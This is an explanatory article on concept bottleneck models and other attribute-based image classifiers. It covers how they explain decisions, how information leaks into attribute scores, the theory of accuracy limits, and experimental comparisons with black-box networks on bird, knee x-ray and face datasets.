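# Explaining classifiers through human-nameable attributes: faithfulness and accuracy

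## How a classifier explains a decision through attributes

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as the species of a bird or the severity of arthritis in a knee. Most current classifiers are neural networks that learn to predict the label directly from pixels, and the quantities they compute along the way have no names that a birder or a radiologist would recognise. A smaller family of classifiers first estimates nameable properties, such as whether the bird has a red wing or a crest, or whether the x-ray shows a bone spur, and then picks the label from those estimates. The estimates can then serve as an explanation of the label. The question is whether such a classifier can give true explanations and still be right as often as a network that predicts the label directly.

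An *attribute* is a property of the input that a person can name and check; much of the literature calls it a "concept". The standard design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), a classifier that first predicts a score for each attribute and then predicts the label from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its current name. Researchers usually compare a CBM with a black-box classifier, a network that learns to predict the label from the input without an attribute layer. Interest has grown quickly since 2020, and *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on these models.

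### From image to attributes to label

For a photograph, the input x is the list of pixel values. A network g turns x into k attribute scores, g(x), each of which measures how likely or how strongly one attribute is present. A function f, the label predictor, turns these scores into a label, so the model's output is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues build g from an ordinary image network by resizing one layer to k units and adding a training penalty for differences between each unit's output and the human annotation for one attribute. Training therefore requires images with both attribute annotations and labels, but the finished model needs only the image. The model's task accuracy is how often the label is right, and its attribute accuracy is how often the scores match the annotations.

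Knab and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which g is a deep network and f is a simple function, often linear. This makes f easier to inspect than g, so the explanation begins at the attribute scores. It can show why the classifier chose a species given a red wing, but not why g scored the wing as red.

A linear label predictor has one weight per attribute for each class. The total for a class is the sum of weight times score, plus a constant that the example below sets to zero, and the class with the highest total wins. Each product of weight and score is that attribute's contribution. Suppose a model looks at a photograph and two species are in contention:

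| Attribute | Score | Weight for A | Contribution to A | Weight for B | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red wing | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 2.0 | 1.80 |
| crest | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| curved beak | 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.15 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| **total** | | | **2.45** | | **2.00** |

The model chooses species A. The red wing makes the largest contribution to A's score, but it adds the same 1.80 to B's, so it doesn't separate the two. The crest puts A ahead by 0.80, and the beak reduces that lead by 0.35. If a birder checks the photograph and finds ruffled feathers where the model found a crest, they can set the crest score to 0. This lowers A to 1.65, leaves B at 2.00 and changes the label to B. Researchers call it an intervention when a person replaces a predicted attribute score with a corrected value and the model recomputes the label. The explanation can also be stated as a counterfactual: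 without the crest, the model would have chosen B.

That counterfactual describes the model, not the bird. Koh and colleagues give a medical example in which swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it. A model can still use swelling to predict how bad the arthritis is, and correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the prediction, even though making a healthy knee swell would not cause arthritis.

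In most of the bird models that Koh and colleagues trained, f receives each attribute's logit instead of the probability used in the table. The logit is an unbounded number that is negative when the attribute is probably absent. A probability of 0.1 corresponds to a logit of about −2.2. With the same weight of −1.5, the missing curved beak would then add 3.3 to A instead of subtracting 0.15, so an absent attribute can affect the result as much as a present one. In their knee models, f is a small three-layer network with no single weight per attribute, so the explanation has to come from changing a score and observing how the output changes.

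### Training the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In independent training, g learns to predict the annotations from the images, and f separately learns to predict the label from the true annotations. The drawback is that f, once in use, receives g's predictions, which contain errors and in-between values that were absent from f's training data.

Sequential training removes the mismatch. The developer trains g first, in the same way, and then trains f on g's predicted scores. If g tends to confuse a red belly with a reddish-brown one, f can learn to give both attributes less weight.

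Joint training adjusts g and f together to minimise one loss, summed over the training images:

L(f(g(x)), y) + λ × [ℓ(g₁(x), c₁) + … + ℓ(gₖ(x), cₖ)]

Here L measures the error in predicting the true label y, ℓ measures the error of each attribute score against its annotation c, and λ sets how much the attribute errors count. The model becomes a black-box classifier as λ approaches zero and approaches the sequential scheme as λ goes to infinity. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best task accuracy while keeping attribute accuracy high, which was 1 for knee x-rays and 0.01 for birds. The bird loss adds up 112 attribute errors, so even at λ = 0.01 they carry a combined weight of about 1.1, against 1 for the label. For the knee models, which have only ten attributes, λ = 0.01 was too small, and the scores no longer matched the radiologists' annotations well.

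Joint training can make the labels more accurate but the explanations less faithful. Because the label error also shapes g, training can lower the total loss by shifting the attribute scores in whatever direction helps f choose the label, even if the shift has nothing to do with the named attribute. In sequential training the label error doesn't affect g, but f can still use any extra information that g's scores happen to carry.

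### What the label predictor receives

In a strict bottleneck, f receives only the attribute scores, so two photographs with identical scores must get the same label, however different they look. Knab and colleagues point out that this design assumes completeness, meaning that once the attributes are known, the image adds no information about the label. The architecture does not guarantee completeness. If the assumption is false, the missing information is either lost, which reduces accuracy, or ends up in the scores.

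Some designers respond by adding a side channel, a path by which f receives information outside the attribute scores. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, note that this improves accuracy but that predictions may then rest on representations nobody can interpret. In the bird example, suppose a side channel adds 0.6 to species A. The attribute contributions in the table don't change, but setting the crest to 0 now leaves A at 2.25, still ahead of B, so it is no longer true that A won because of the crest. Koh and colleagues add that the side channel may also pick up the crest, in which case a person who corrects the crest score corrects only one of the two places where the crest has an influence.

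A post-hoc explanation starts from an existing black-box classifier. The analyst leaves the classifier unchanged, which preserves its accuracy, and searches its internal activations for attributes. One common tool is a linear probe, a simple model that learns to predict an attribute such as "narrow joint space" from the activity of one layer. Koh and colleagues call interpretations of this kind "suggestive but fraught". A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it, and Koh and colleagues saw no clear way to alter the activations so that only the network's finding about the joint space would change. Concept activation vectors, another post-hoc tool, partly address whether the network uses an attribute. Knab and colleagues explain that this tool identifies a direction in the network's internal space that corresponds to an attribute,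 and the analyst can then measure how sensitive the prediction is to changes in that direction.

### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

Any of these designs can list attributes such as "red wing, crest, no curved beak" beside the name of a species. The explanation is plausible if a birder finds it convincing, but it is faithful only if it states what determined the decision. For an explanation by attributes, faithfulness requires two conditions, either of which can fail without the other: the label must follow from the attribute scores, and each score must measure the attribute it is named after.

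A network with separate outputs for attributes and label is the clearest case of a label that does not follow from the attribute scores. Koh and colleagues trained such networks for comparison, using the attributes only as an extra training target. Even if the network predicts the attributes very accurately, changing those predictions does not change the label, because the network computes both from shared layers. With a side channel, the label depends only partly on the attribute scores, and a post-hoc explanation does not establish how much the label depends on the attributes, if at all.

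A strict bottleneck rules this failure out by construction, which is the main reason to trust it, but its scores may still not measure the attributes they are named for. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, review two forms of this problem. One is leakage, where a score carries information beyond its named attribute. If g gives crest scores of 0.80 to one crested species and 0.85 to another, both scores correctly indicate a crest, but they also partly encode the species, and f can use the difference to tell the two apart. The other is a lack of grounding, where a score does not depend on the evidence a person would use. For example, a crest score might respond to the foliage behind the bird because crested birds in the training photographs tend to sit in trees.

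High attribute accuracy is weak evidence against either form. An evaluator who rounds scores at 0.5 counts both 0.80 and 0.85 as correct and misses the code. For the foliage kind of error, Koh and colleagues caution that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can still reach high attribute accuracy if the validation images are skewed in the same way as the training images.

### The attribute classifiers of 2009

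Before this design had a name, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) used it in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for attributes such as age group, hair colour and bags under the eyes. For training labels, they asked three online workers about each image and kept only unanimous answers, which yielded over 125,000 labels for less than $5,000. The classifiers turned each photograph into a list of 65 scores, and a final classifier compared the two lists.

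In 2009, classifiers that worked through nameable attributes were right 83.62% of the time on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of 13,233 photographs, and made about 24% fewer errors than the best earlier method. The researchers observed that many cues to a person's identity are hard to describe concisely, so they added "simile" classifiers, which score how much a mouth or nose resembles that of a reference person. The two kinds of classifier together reached 85.29%. The researchers also used six measurements outside the attributes, including head angle and image file size, which gave a slight gain and would now be called a small side channel.

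Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, instead wanted to use attributes to recognise animals for which the classifier had no training images. ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009) describes their dataset as having 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal and a table listing 85 attribute values for each kind, which goes back to a 1991 article in *Cognitive Science*. A system can learn to detect stripes and paws from images of some animals, then identify a new animal by comparing the attributes it detects with that animal's row in the table.

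Neural networks that learned directly from pixels soon overtook both lines of work in accuracy. On the face benchmark, DeepFace, a 2014 Facebook system, reached 97.35%, and *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) reported 99.63%. These results are poor evidence that explaining decisions through attributes reduces accuracy, although Koh and colleagues say they left that impression. Kumar and colleagues fed their attribute classifiers hand-designed image features such as edge strengths, whereas the later systems learned their own features from far more data. *Dataset Cleaning* (2020) reports training sets of 4 million face images for DeepFace and 200 million for FaceNet. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from dropping the attributes and how much from better features and more photographs. Measuring the effect of attributes requires training the same modern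 network with and without an attribute layer, as Koh and colleagues did in 2020.

### The bird dataset and its annotations

Much of the evidence since then comes from one collection of photographs, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes 11,788 images of 200 species, gathered from Flickr. Its 312 yes-or-no attributes come from an online tool for identifying birds and fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Online workers labelled every image with these attributes and marked the positions of 15 body parts, so researchers can check whether a score for wing colour depends on the wing.

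The original annotations are instance-level, meaning that each image has its own. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) explains that a single worker supplied each image's annotations, along with a certainty rating from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely). The workers were not bird experts, and Koh and colleagues found the annotations noisy. For the same species, some workers recorded a red belly and others a rufous one. The researchers therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having them. They then kept only the attributes that at least 10 species have after the vote, which reduced the number of attributes from 312 to 112.

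Most later work on CUB uses these class-level annotations, in which all images of a species share one list of attributes. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat the 112 attributes as answers to 28 questions that a person could answer by looking, such as the colour of the wing. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses both the full set and a deliberately incomplete set of 22 attributes in 7 groups, to test how models perform with too few attributes for the 200 species.

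Voting removes noise, but it gives every photograph of a species the same attribute labels, and some of those labels can be wrong for a particular photograph. Males and females of a species can look different, as can young birds and adults, and a branch may hide the part that an attribute describes. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports this problem in an experiment with two kinds of sparrow. Some photographs were annotated for a chest or a flank that was not visible, and the researchers had to discard them before asking people to judge the model's scores. Class-level annotation also lets a network match the attribute labels by recognising the species first.

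Koh and colleagues' other test case, knee x-rays, differs on both counts. The x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study that followed patients at risk of the disease, and radiologists annotated each of the 36,369 examples individually. The ten attributes, which describe bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and hardening of the bone, are among the things radiologists look at when they assign the severity grade that the model has to predict. It is therefore more reasonable to assume that the attributes are complete for the knees than for the birds, where 112 attributes may not be enough to tell 200 species apart in a photograph.

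Caltech (2011) warns that CUB's test photographs may overlap with ImageNet, the large image collection on which developers commonly pretrain their networks. The bird models of Koh and colleagues start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Any overlap could inflate the measured accuracy of both the bottleneck models and the black-box classifiers, so it casts more doubt on the absolute figures than on the gap between the two kinds of model.

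## What theory says about the accuracy cost

Training the same network with and without an attribute layer shows the accuracy gap for one dataset and one set of attributes. Probability theory shows more generally when a gap is unavoidable, however good the network is.

Take a strict bottleneck whose attribute scores are exactly right, so that the label predictor receives the true attribute values C and nothing else. Since images with the same values must get the same label, the model's best choice for each combination of values is the label that is most common among those images. The highest accuracy that anyone can reach from C is therefore

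E[ max over y of P(y | C) ]

The accuracy ceiling for a label predictor that sees only the true attributes C is the share of images that have the most common label within each combination of attributes, averaged over all combinations and weighted by how often each occurs. The same formula with the image X in place of C gives the ceiling for a black-box classifier. If the image determines the attributes, the ceiling for C is never higher than the ceiling for X, and no training method can remove the difference as long as the label predictor sees only the true attributes.

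A related quantity, the conditional mutual information I(Y;X|C), measures the information lost, as the number of bits the image X adds about the label Y beyond what the attributes C provide. When it is zero, the attributes are complete and the bottleneck does not reduce accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the usual assumption behind CBMs as I(Y;X|C) ≈ 0.

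A classifier can lose information without losing accuracy. Suppose that 80% of the birds with a certain combination of attributes belong to one species, and that a closer look at the photograph would raise this probability to 95% for half of these birds and lower it to 65% for the rest. The photograph adds information, but accuracy stays at 80% because the best guess is the same species in both cases.

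### Four species and two attributes

Suppose four equally common species differ only in wing colour and whether they have a crest. The last two columns of the table show a soft wing score that a network might produce and the same score after rounding.

| Species | Wing | Crest | Soft "red wing" score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | yes | 0.95 | 1 |
| 2 | red | no | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | black | yes | 0.25 | 0 |
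| 4 | black | no | 0.05 | 0 |

Wing colour and crest together identify the species, so accuracy can reach 100% with both attributes. The true wing colour alone leaves two equally common species to choose from, which limits accuracy to 50%. Identifying one of four equally common species takes 2 bits of information, and wing colour provides 1 bit. If the photograph always shows whether there is a crest, it provides the other bit, so I(Y;X|C) = 1 bit.

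*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) turns completeness into a score. It is the best accuracy recoverable from the attribute scores minus the accuracy of random guessing, divided by the full model's accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing. For a black-box classifier that always names the right species, if true wing colour allows 50% accuracy and random guessing gives 25%, wing colour has a completeness of (50 − 25) / (100 − 25), or one third.

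Completeness need not grow steadily as attributes are added. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a label that depends on whether the number of attributes present is odd. Each attribute is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows all the attributes can always give the label, but if even one is unknown they can only guess, because that attribute decides between odd and even. Completeness therefore falls from 1 to 0 when a single attribute is left out. This makes the number of relevant attributes in a model a poor predictor of the accuracy it can reach.

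### How a wing score can carry the crest

The 50% limit applies to the true wing colour, but not to the soft score in the table. Rounding that score gives the correct wing colour for every bird, so attribute accuracy is 100%. But each of the four species has a different score, so a label predictor can use it to distinguish them.

Even a linear label predictor can do this. For example, species 1 to 4 could have the weights 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the constants −1.5, −0.65, −0.15 and 0. A score of 0.75 then produces totals of 0.75, 0.85, 0.60 and 0, so the model predicts species 2. The other three scores also lead to the right species, which brings accuracy back to 100%. But the explanation for species 2 is "red wing" and omits the missing crest that separated it from species 1. If a birder confirms the red wing by setting the score to 1, the model switches to species 1.

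An analyst who computes the completeness score from the model's own scores can miss the problem. The soft wing score has a completeness of 1, although wing colour itself has a completeness of one third. A high value shows that the scores contain enough information to predict the label, but not that the named attributes do.

Espinosa Zarlenga formally defines two forms of leakage, where Cᵢ is the true value of an attribute and Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it. *Task leakage* occurs when I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y), meaning that the representation carries more information about the label than the true value does. In the example, wing colour carries 1 bit about the species and the wing score carries 2. *Inter-attribute leakage* occurs when I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ), meaning that the representation carries more information about some other attribute than the true value does. Among these four species, wing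 colour carries no information about the crest, while the wing score determines it completely and so carries 1 bit.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) define leakage differently in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-based Methods*, as I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information all the scores together give about the label beyond what all the true attributes give. Because the scores are computed from the image, this quantity cannot exceed I(Y;X|C), and it is zero when the attributes are complete.

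The definitions can disagree. Suppose the model gains a correct crest score but keeps its coded wing score. The wing score still carries 2 bits about the species instead of 1, so it has task leakage. Under Makonnen and colleagues' definition there is no leakage, because the true wing colour and crest together determine the species. Their definition is suited to testing whether accuracy depends on unnamed information. Testing whether each score means what its name says requires a comparison attribute by attribute.

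Rounding the scores before they reach the label predictor would destroy the code in the table, but in general rounding does not guarantee that a score represents its named attribute. Eight hard attributes allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations, enough to give each of the 200 species in CUB its own code, whatever the attributes are called. Hard scores that match the true attributes on every image cannot carry such a code, so the network can add the extra information only by making mistakes, though it needs very few. If two equally common species share the same true list of 112 attributes, a network can separate them by consistently getting one attribute wrong for one of the species and still have 99.6% attribute accuracy on the pair.

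Researchers disagree about whether hard scores leak. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found leakage in hard scores, though less than in soft ones. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, treat hard models as free of leakage by definition. The views differ partly because Parisini and colleagues use "hard" only for models with independent training, in which the label predictor cannot learn to use information encoded in the mistakes of the network that predicts the attributes.

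### The case that interpretability need not cost accuracy

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that models do not have to lose accuracy to be interpretable. She recommended using models that people can understand directly instead of fitting explanations to black boxes. Her claim covers "structured data with meaningful features", for which she said simple classifiers often perform about as well as complex ones after preprocessing (quoted in The Next Web, 2020). She added that more interpretability can even improve overall accuracy.

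Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer an explanation of why simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. Many models usually fit a dataset almost equally well, and the *Rashomon set* contains every model in a given class whose training loss is within θ of the best. If this set makes up a large part of the class, we can reasonably expect some of its models to be simple. Semenova and colleagues prove that a simpler model of nearly equal accuracy exists under certain assumptions about how well the simpler class can approximate the larger one.

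Experiments on 52 datasets from a public repository used decision trees of increasing depth for classification and polynomials of increasing degree for regression. In all 52, training error first fell as the class of models grew, then levelled off while good models made up a shrinking share of the class. Beyond that turning point, extra complexity improved accuracy on the training data only slightly.

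Searching for the best simple model can be slow, so it helps to have a quick way to judge beforehand whether an accurate one is likely to exist. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a rule of thumb from Semenova and colleagues. If several standard methods, such as logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, perform similarly, a large Rashomon set is more likely, and with it a simple model of similar accuracy.

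More recent work still supports the claim for tabular data, with some qualifications. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, argue that modern algorithms can find short sets of rules about as accurate as black boxes. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks, in which the main transparent model trailed the best black-box method by less than 5% in accuracy on average. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues instead that intrinsically explainable models cannot adequately represent many real problems.

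### From tables to images

In a table of loan applications, the columns already have names, such as income and age. Zhong and colleagues can therefore define a faithful explanation of a refusal as one that contains all the conditions of some rule in the model that the applicant meets. A rule that refuses anyone with an income below a threshold uses the income recorded in the table. Rudin's argument does not cover estimating attributes from pixels, which a bird classifier has to do with a neural network. Its estimate of "red wing" may also contain information about the crest.

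The Rashomon argument also depends on some of the many accurate models working through the chosen attributes, which may not be the case for images. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. The attainable-accuracy formula can show that this has happened. Suppose that thousands of different networks classify the four species perfectly, and that a developer accepts any model within five percentage points of the best. A model that uses only true wing colour is right at most half the time, so none of the accepted models can be of this kind.

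As a rule of thumb, similar performance across different learning methods is evidence of a large Rashomon set (the set of models about as accurate as the best one), which is more likely to include an attribute model. This evidence is missing for photographs, where neural networks that learn their own features perform far better than simple methods that work directly on pixels. That doesn't prove that no accurate attribute model exists.

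The argument applies better to the label predictor than to the network that produces the scores. The scores form a table with named columns, and a simple function of them may be enough for the task. Parisini and colleagues tested cases where it isn't, using linear label predictors trained on the true attribute values of three synthetic datasets. Accuracy was 100% when the label was a linear function of the attributes. It fell to 68.7%, 80.7% and 85.9% when they added non-linear terms to the rule for the label, although the attributes still determined the label. The researchers designed these tasks so that a linear function would fail, so the results show that a simple label predictor can itself reduce accuracy, but not how often it does so in practice.

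### When restricting the models helps

The ceiling holds because removing classifiers from a class cannot improve the best one in it. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) show in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* how interpretability can still improve accuracy, as Rudin suggests. They leave "interpretable" undefined and assume only that someone has marked some of the available classifiers as acceptable. The developer then picks the classifier with the fewest training errors, either from the full class or from the acceptable subset.

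The expected error of the chosen classifier has two parts. *Approximation error* is the error of the best classifier in the class, which cannot fall when the class shrinks. *Estimation error* is the additional error from using a limited sample to choose, since a worse classifier may fit that sample best by luck. This has fewer chances to happen in a smaller class. Restricting the class improves accuracy if estimation error falls by more than approximation error rises, and reduces accuracy if it falls by less.

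The amount of data matters because estimation error shrinks as the sample grows. For m training examples, the standard bound on this error is roughly proportional to √(d/m), where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. Ignoring constants, if d is 100 for the full class and 25 for the interpretable one, the bounds with 10,000 examples are 0.10 and 0.05, so the restriction could make up for a noticeable rise in approximation error. With a million examples the bounds are 0.010 and 0.005, so the restriction gains little. In the limit only the approximation error remains, and for a strict bottleneck with correct attributes and a flexible label predictor, the attainable-accuracy formula gives the resulting accuracy.

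The smaller class's advantage can disappear even with a moderate amount of data. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that when a class contains a nearly perfect classifier, the bound may shrink in proportion to d/m rather than √(d/m). If only the full class's bound shrinks this way in the example, it is 0.01 at 10,000 examples, compared with 0.05 for the smaller class.

Their account applies only partly to attribute classifiers, because it concerns tasks with two labels and compares classes of models trained on the same information. A CBM is usually trained with attribute annotations that the black-box classifier doesn't receive. If the CBM is more accurate, the reason may be the extra annotations rather than the restriction.

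Dziugaite and colleagues also describe a computational difficulty. A readable and accurate model can exist even when there is no practical way to find it. Consider rules with three alternatives, each a list of conditions, such as "(red wing and crest) or (curved beak and no crest) or (white belly)". No efficient algorithm can always find an accurate rule of this form, unless a widely doubted conjecture about computation is true. An efficient algorithm does exist if it may instead return an equivalent rule that joins many three-part conditions with "and". But 112 attributes give (2 × 112)³, or about 11 million, possible conditions, and the resulting rule may be too long to read.

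### When learned attributes must match the intended ones

Even a model that loses no accuracy may have learned the wrong attributes. Researchers call the intended attributes *identifiable* if successful training has to recover them. Training on labels alone doesn't make them identifiable. In the four-species example, suppose a network with two hard scores learns only from species labels. There are 24 ways to give each species its own pair of scores, and a flexible label predictor can reach 100% accuracy with any of them. In eight of these, one score tracks wing colour and the other tracks crest, possibly with the names swapped or the values reversed. In the other 16, one of the scores tracks whether a bird has exactly one of the two attributes (or the reverse), a property that a birder wouldn't name.

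Writing the label predictor by hand does not solve this problem in general, as Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They study *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a model reaches high accuracy with low-quality attributes even though the rule from attributes to label is fixed in advance. For instance, suppose the label is "yes" when a bird has exactly one of the two attributes. For each species, two of the four possible score pairs give the right label, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to score the four species without a label error. Only one of the 16 gives every species its true attributes.

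Bortolotti and colleagues derive conditions under which training must recover both the intended attributes and the intended label predictor. In their experiments, existing methods often failed to meet those conditions, even when combined with several strategies against shortcuts. High task accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that a model has learned the correct attributes. Yeh and colleagues note a related result by Locatello and colleagues, who showed that a system can't discover meaningful attributes from unlabelled data without some built-in assumptions about those attributes.

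Attribute annotations remove much of the ambiguity, because the scores of a network that swaps wing colour and crest won't match them. But annotations constrain only the value of a score on images like the annotated ones, not which parts of the image determine it, so a crest score that responds to foliage can still match them.

### How complete real attribute sets are

All these results either assume that the list of attributes is complete or work out what follows if it isn't. They can't establish how complete a particular list is, because that depends on how attributes, images and labels occur together in the world. Researchers can know how complete a list is when they construct the data themselves. Parisini and colleagues started with three synthetic datasets in which the true attributes gave 100% accuracy, and removed roughly a third of the attributes from each. Accuracy from the true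 values of the remaining attributes fell to 78.6%, 74.9% and 65.5%, so the fraction removed was not enough to predict the loss.

For real photographs, the highest accuracy achievable from the image is unknown. The best existing black-box classifier gives only a lower bound on it, so a list of attributes that appears complete today may prove incomplete once someone trains a better network.

Class-level annotation, as in CUB, creates another difficulty. If no two species have the same list of attributes, the annotations always identify the species and the formula gives 100%. But a model has to work from the photograph, in which a branch may hide the crest.

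The loss of accuracy is easier to see when the list of attributes is shorter. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on CUB with only 22 attributes. An independently trained CBM classified 47.6% of the photographs correctly, while a model with a side channel of 500 unnamed values reached 73.3%. After several corrections to its attribute scores, the model with the side channel also did better than the CBM given all 22 true values, so errors in predicting the attributes can't account for the whole difference.

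Espinosa Zarlenga considers incompleteness normal, because annotation is expensive and developers can't foresee every attribute a task will need, and therefore defends some leakage as benign. As further evidence of incompleteness, the paper cites CBMs that obtain their attributes without human annotation and still trail black-box classifiers. This evidence is weaker than the 22-attribute experiment, because the gap could come from inaccurate scores or an overly simple label predictor as well as from missing attributes.

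## Accuracy with attributes labelled by people

Only experiments can show how much accuracy a model loses by relying on a real list of attributes. Later work builds on the comparison that Koh and colleagues made on the knee x-rays and the CUB photographs. The knee models predict a severity grade from 0 to 3, and their error is a root mean square error, roughly the typical distance from the radiologists' grade. The bird models' error is the share of photographs they assign to the wrong species.

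| Model | Knee error (grades) | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| CBM, sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| CBM, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Black-box classifier | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Black-box classifier without a narrow layer | 0.443 | 17.3% |
| Network with separate attribute and label outputs | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the knee task, the joint CBM was slightly more accurate than the black-box classifier, by more than the variation between training runs. On the bird task, the black-box classifier was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the joint CBM and 6.5 points more accurate than the independent one. The independent CBM made 37% more errors than the black-box classifier, so for birds, only the joint CBM fits Koh and colleagues' description of CBMs as comparable to black-box classifiers on both tasks.

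### Why joint training closes most of the gap on birds

The accuracy gap on birds comes from requiring the units to match the annotations, not from the narrow layer itself. The black-box classifier also passes everything through 112 units, but these need not match any attribute, and its error hardly changes without that layer.

In the independent and sequential models, 3.4% of the attribute predictions are wrong, or nearly four of the 112 for an average photograph. Closely related species may differ in only a few attributes, so a few errors can change the label. Sequential training lets the label predictor f learn which scores are unreliable, yet the label error on birds stayed at about 24%. It fell to 19.9% only when g, the network that produces the scores, was also trained to reduce the label error.

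Joint training may have made g more sensitive to details that separate similar species, which would be harmless and would improve the attribute scores. Or it may have shifted the scores for reasons unrelated to the attributes. The joint model's attribute error was slightly lower, at 3.1%, but this could occur under either explanation, because CUB's annotations are class-level and a network that recognises the species better will also match them better.

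Another result fits the idea that f uses small differences between scores. When Koh and colleagues gave f probabilities instead of logits, the joint model's error rose to 22.4%. The conversion shrinks the differences between high scores, so logits of 3 and 6 become probabilities of 0.95 and almost 1.00. The researchers suspect instead that the conversion makes the network harder to train, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

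### Why the knee x-rays show no gap

The sequential and joint models did equally well. Radiologists grade knees by these same attributes, so adjusting the scores to reduce the label error adds little.

This explains why the CBM didn't lose accuracy, but not why it was more accurate than the black-box classifier. The most likely reason is that it was trained on attribute annotations, which the black-box classifier never received. The network with separate outputs had the same annotations but no bottleneck, and its error of 0.425 is within the run-to-run variation of the joint CBM's 0.418, so the bottleneck may have contributed little. On the birds, the joint CBM was 2.4 points less accurate than the black-box classifier and 3.7 points less accurate than a network with the same annotations.

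Annotations also reduced the number of x-rays needed. A sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the knee data matched the black-box classifier trained on all of it. On the bird data, the joint CBM slightly outperformed the black-box classifier only when training data were scarce.

Koh and colleagues sketch a reason for a simplified case in which every relationship is linear and the label depends on the image only through the attributes. They consider the excess error, the part that more training data could remove. Let d be the number of inputs and k the number of attributes, and let σ_C² and σ_Y² be the variance of the noise in the attributes and in the label. With many training examples, the excess error of an independently trained CBM, divided by that of a black-box model, is at most

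[(k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 10 attributes, 1,000 inputs and label noise that has four times the variance of the attribute noise, the bound is (0.04 + 1) / 5, or about 0.21, so the CBM has at most about a fifth of the black-box model's excess error. If the attributes are much noisier than the label, the bound approaches 1 and no longer guarantees a meaningful advantage.

### Concept embedding models

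A single number per attribute leaves little room for details such as the exact shade or pattern of a wing. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, therefore represented each attribute by a vector, a list of numbers. Their model processes a photograph in five steps:

1. An image network turns the photograph into an internal summary.
2. For each attribute, two small layers compute two vectors from this summary, v⁺ for when the attribute is present and v⁻ for when it is absent.
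3. A scoring function takes both vectors and returns the probability p that the attribute is present.
4. The model mixes the vectors into p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻.
5. A linear label predictor receives the mixed vectors of all attributes and chooses the label.

Suppose the two crest vectors are (2, 1) and (0, −1) and p is 0.75. The label predictor then receives (1.5, 0.5). If a birder confirms the crest, p becomes 1 and the label predictor receives (2, 1). The bird model uses 16 numbers per vector, so its label predictor receives 112 × 16 = 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

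Training also includes random interventions, which replace each attribute's p with its true value a quarter of the time. If the bird has a crest, intervening on that attribute leaves only v⁺ in the mix, so the label error adjusts only that vector. This prepares the model for corrections by a person, but slightly lowers its accuracy when no one corrects it.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the model on CUB and on celebrity photographs from CelebA. Eight yes-or-no attributes define the 256 face classes, but the models receive annotations for only six, so even perfect scores for those six only narrow a face down to four possible classes.

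| Model | Bird accuracy | Face accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model | 77.1% | 30.6% |
| CBM with soft scores | 73.0% | 25.1% |
| CBM with hard scores | 67.1% | 24.2% |
| CBM with unnamed extra values | 70.7% | 30.2% |
| Black-box classifier | 73.4% | 26.8% |

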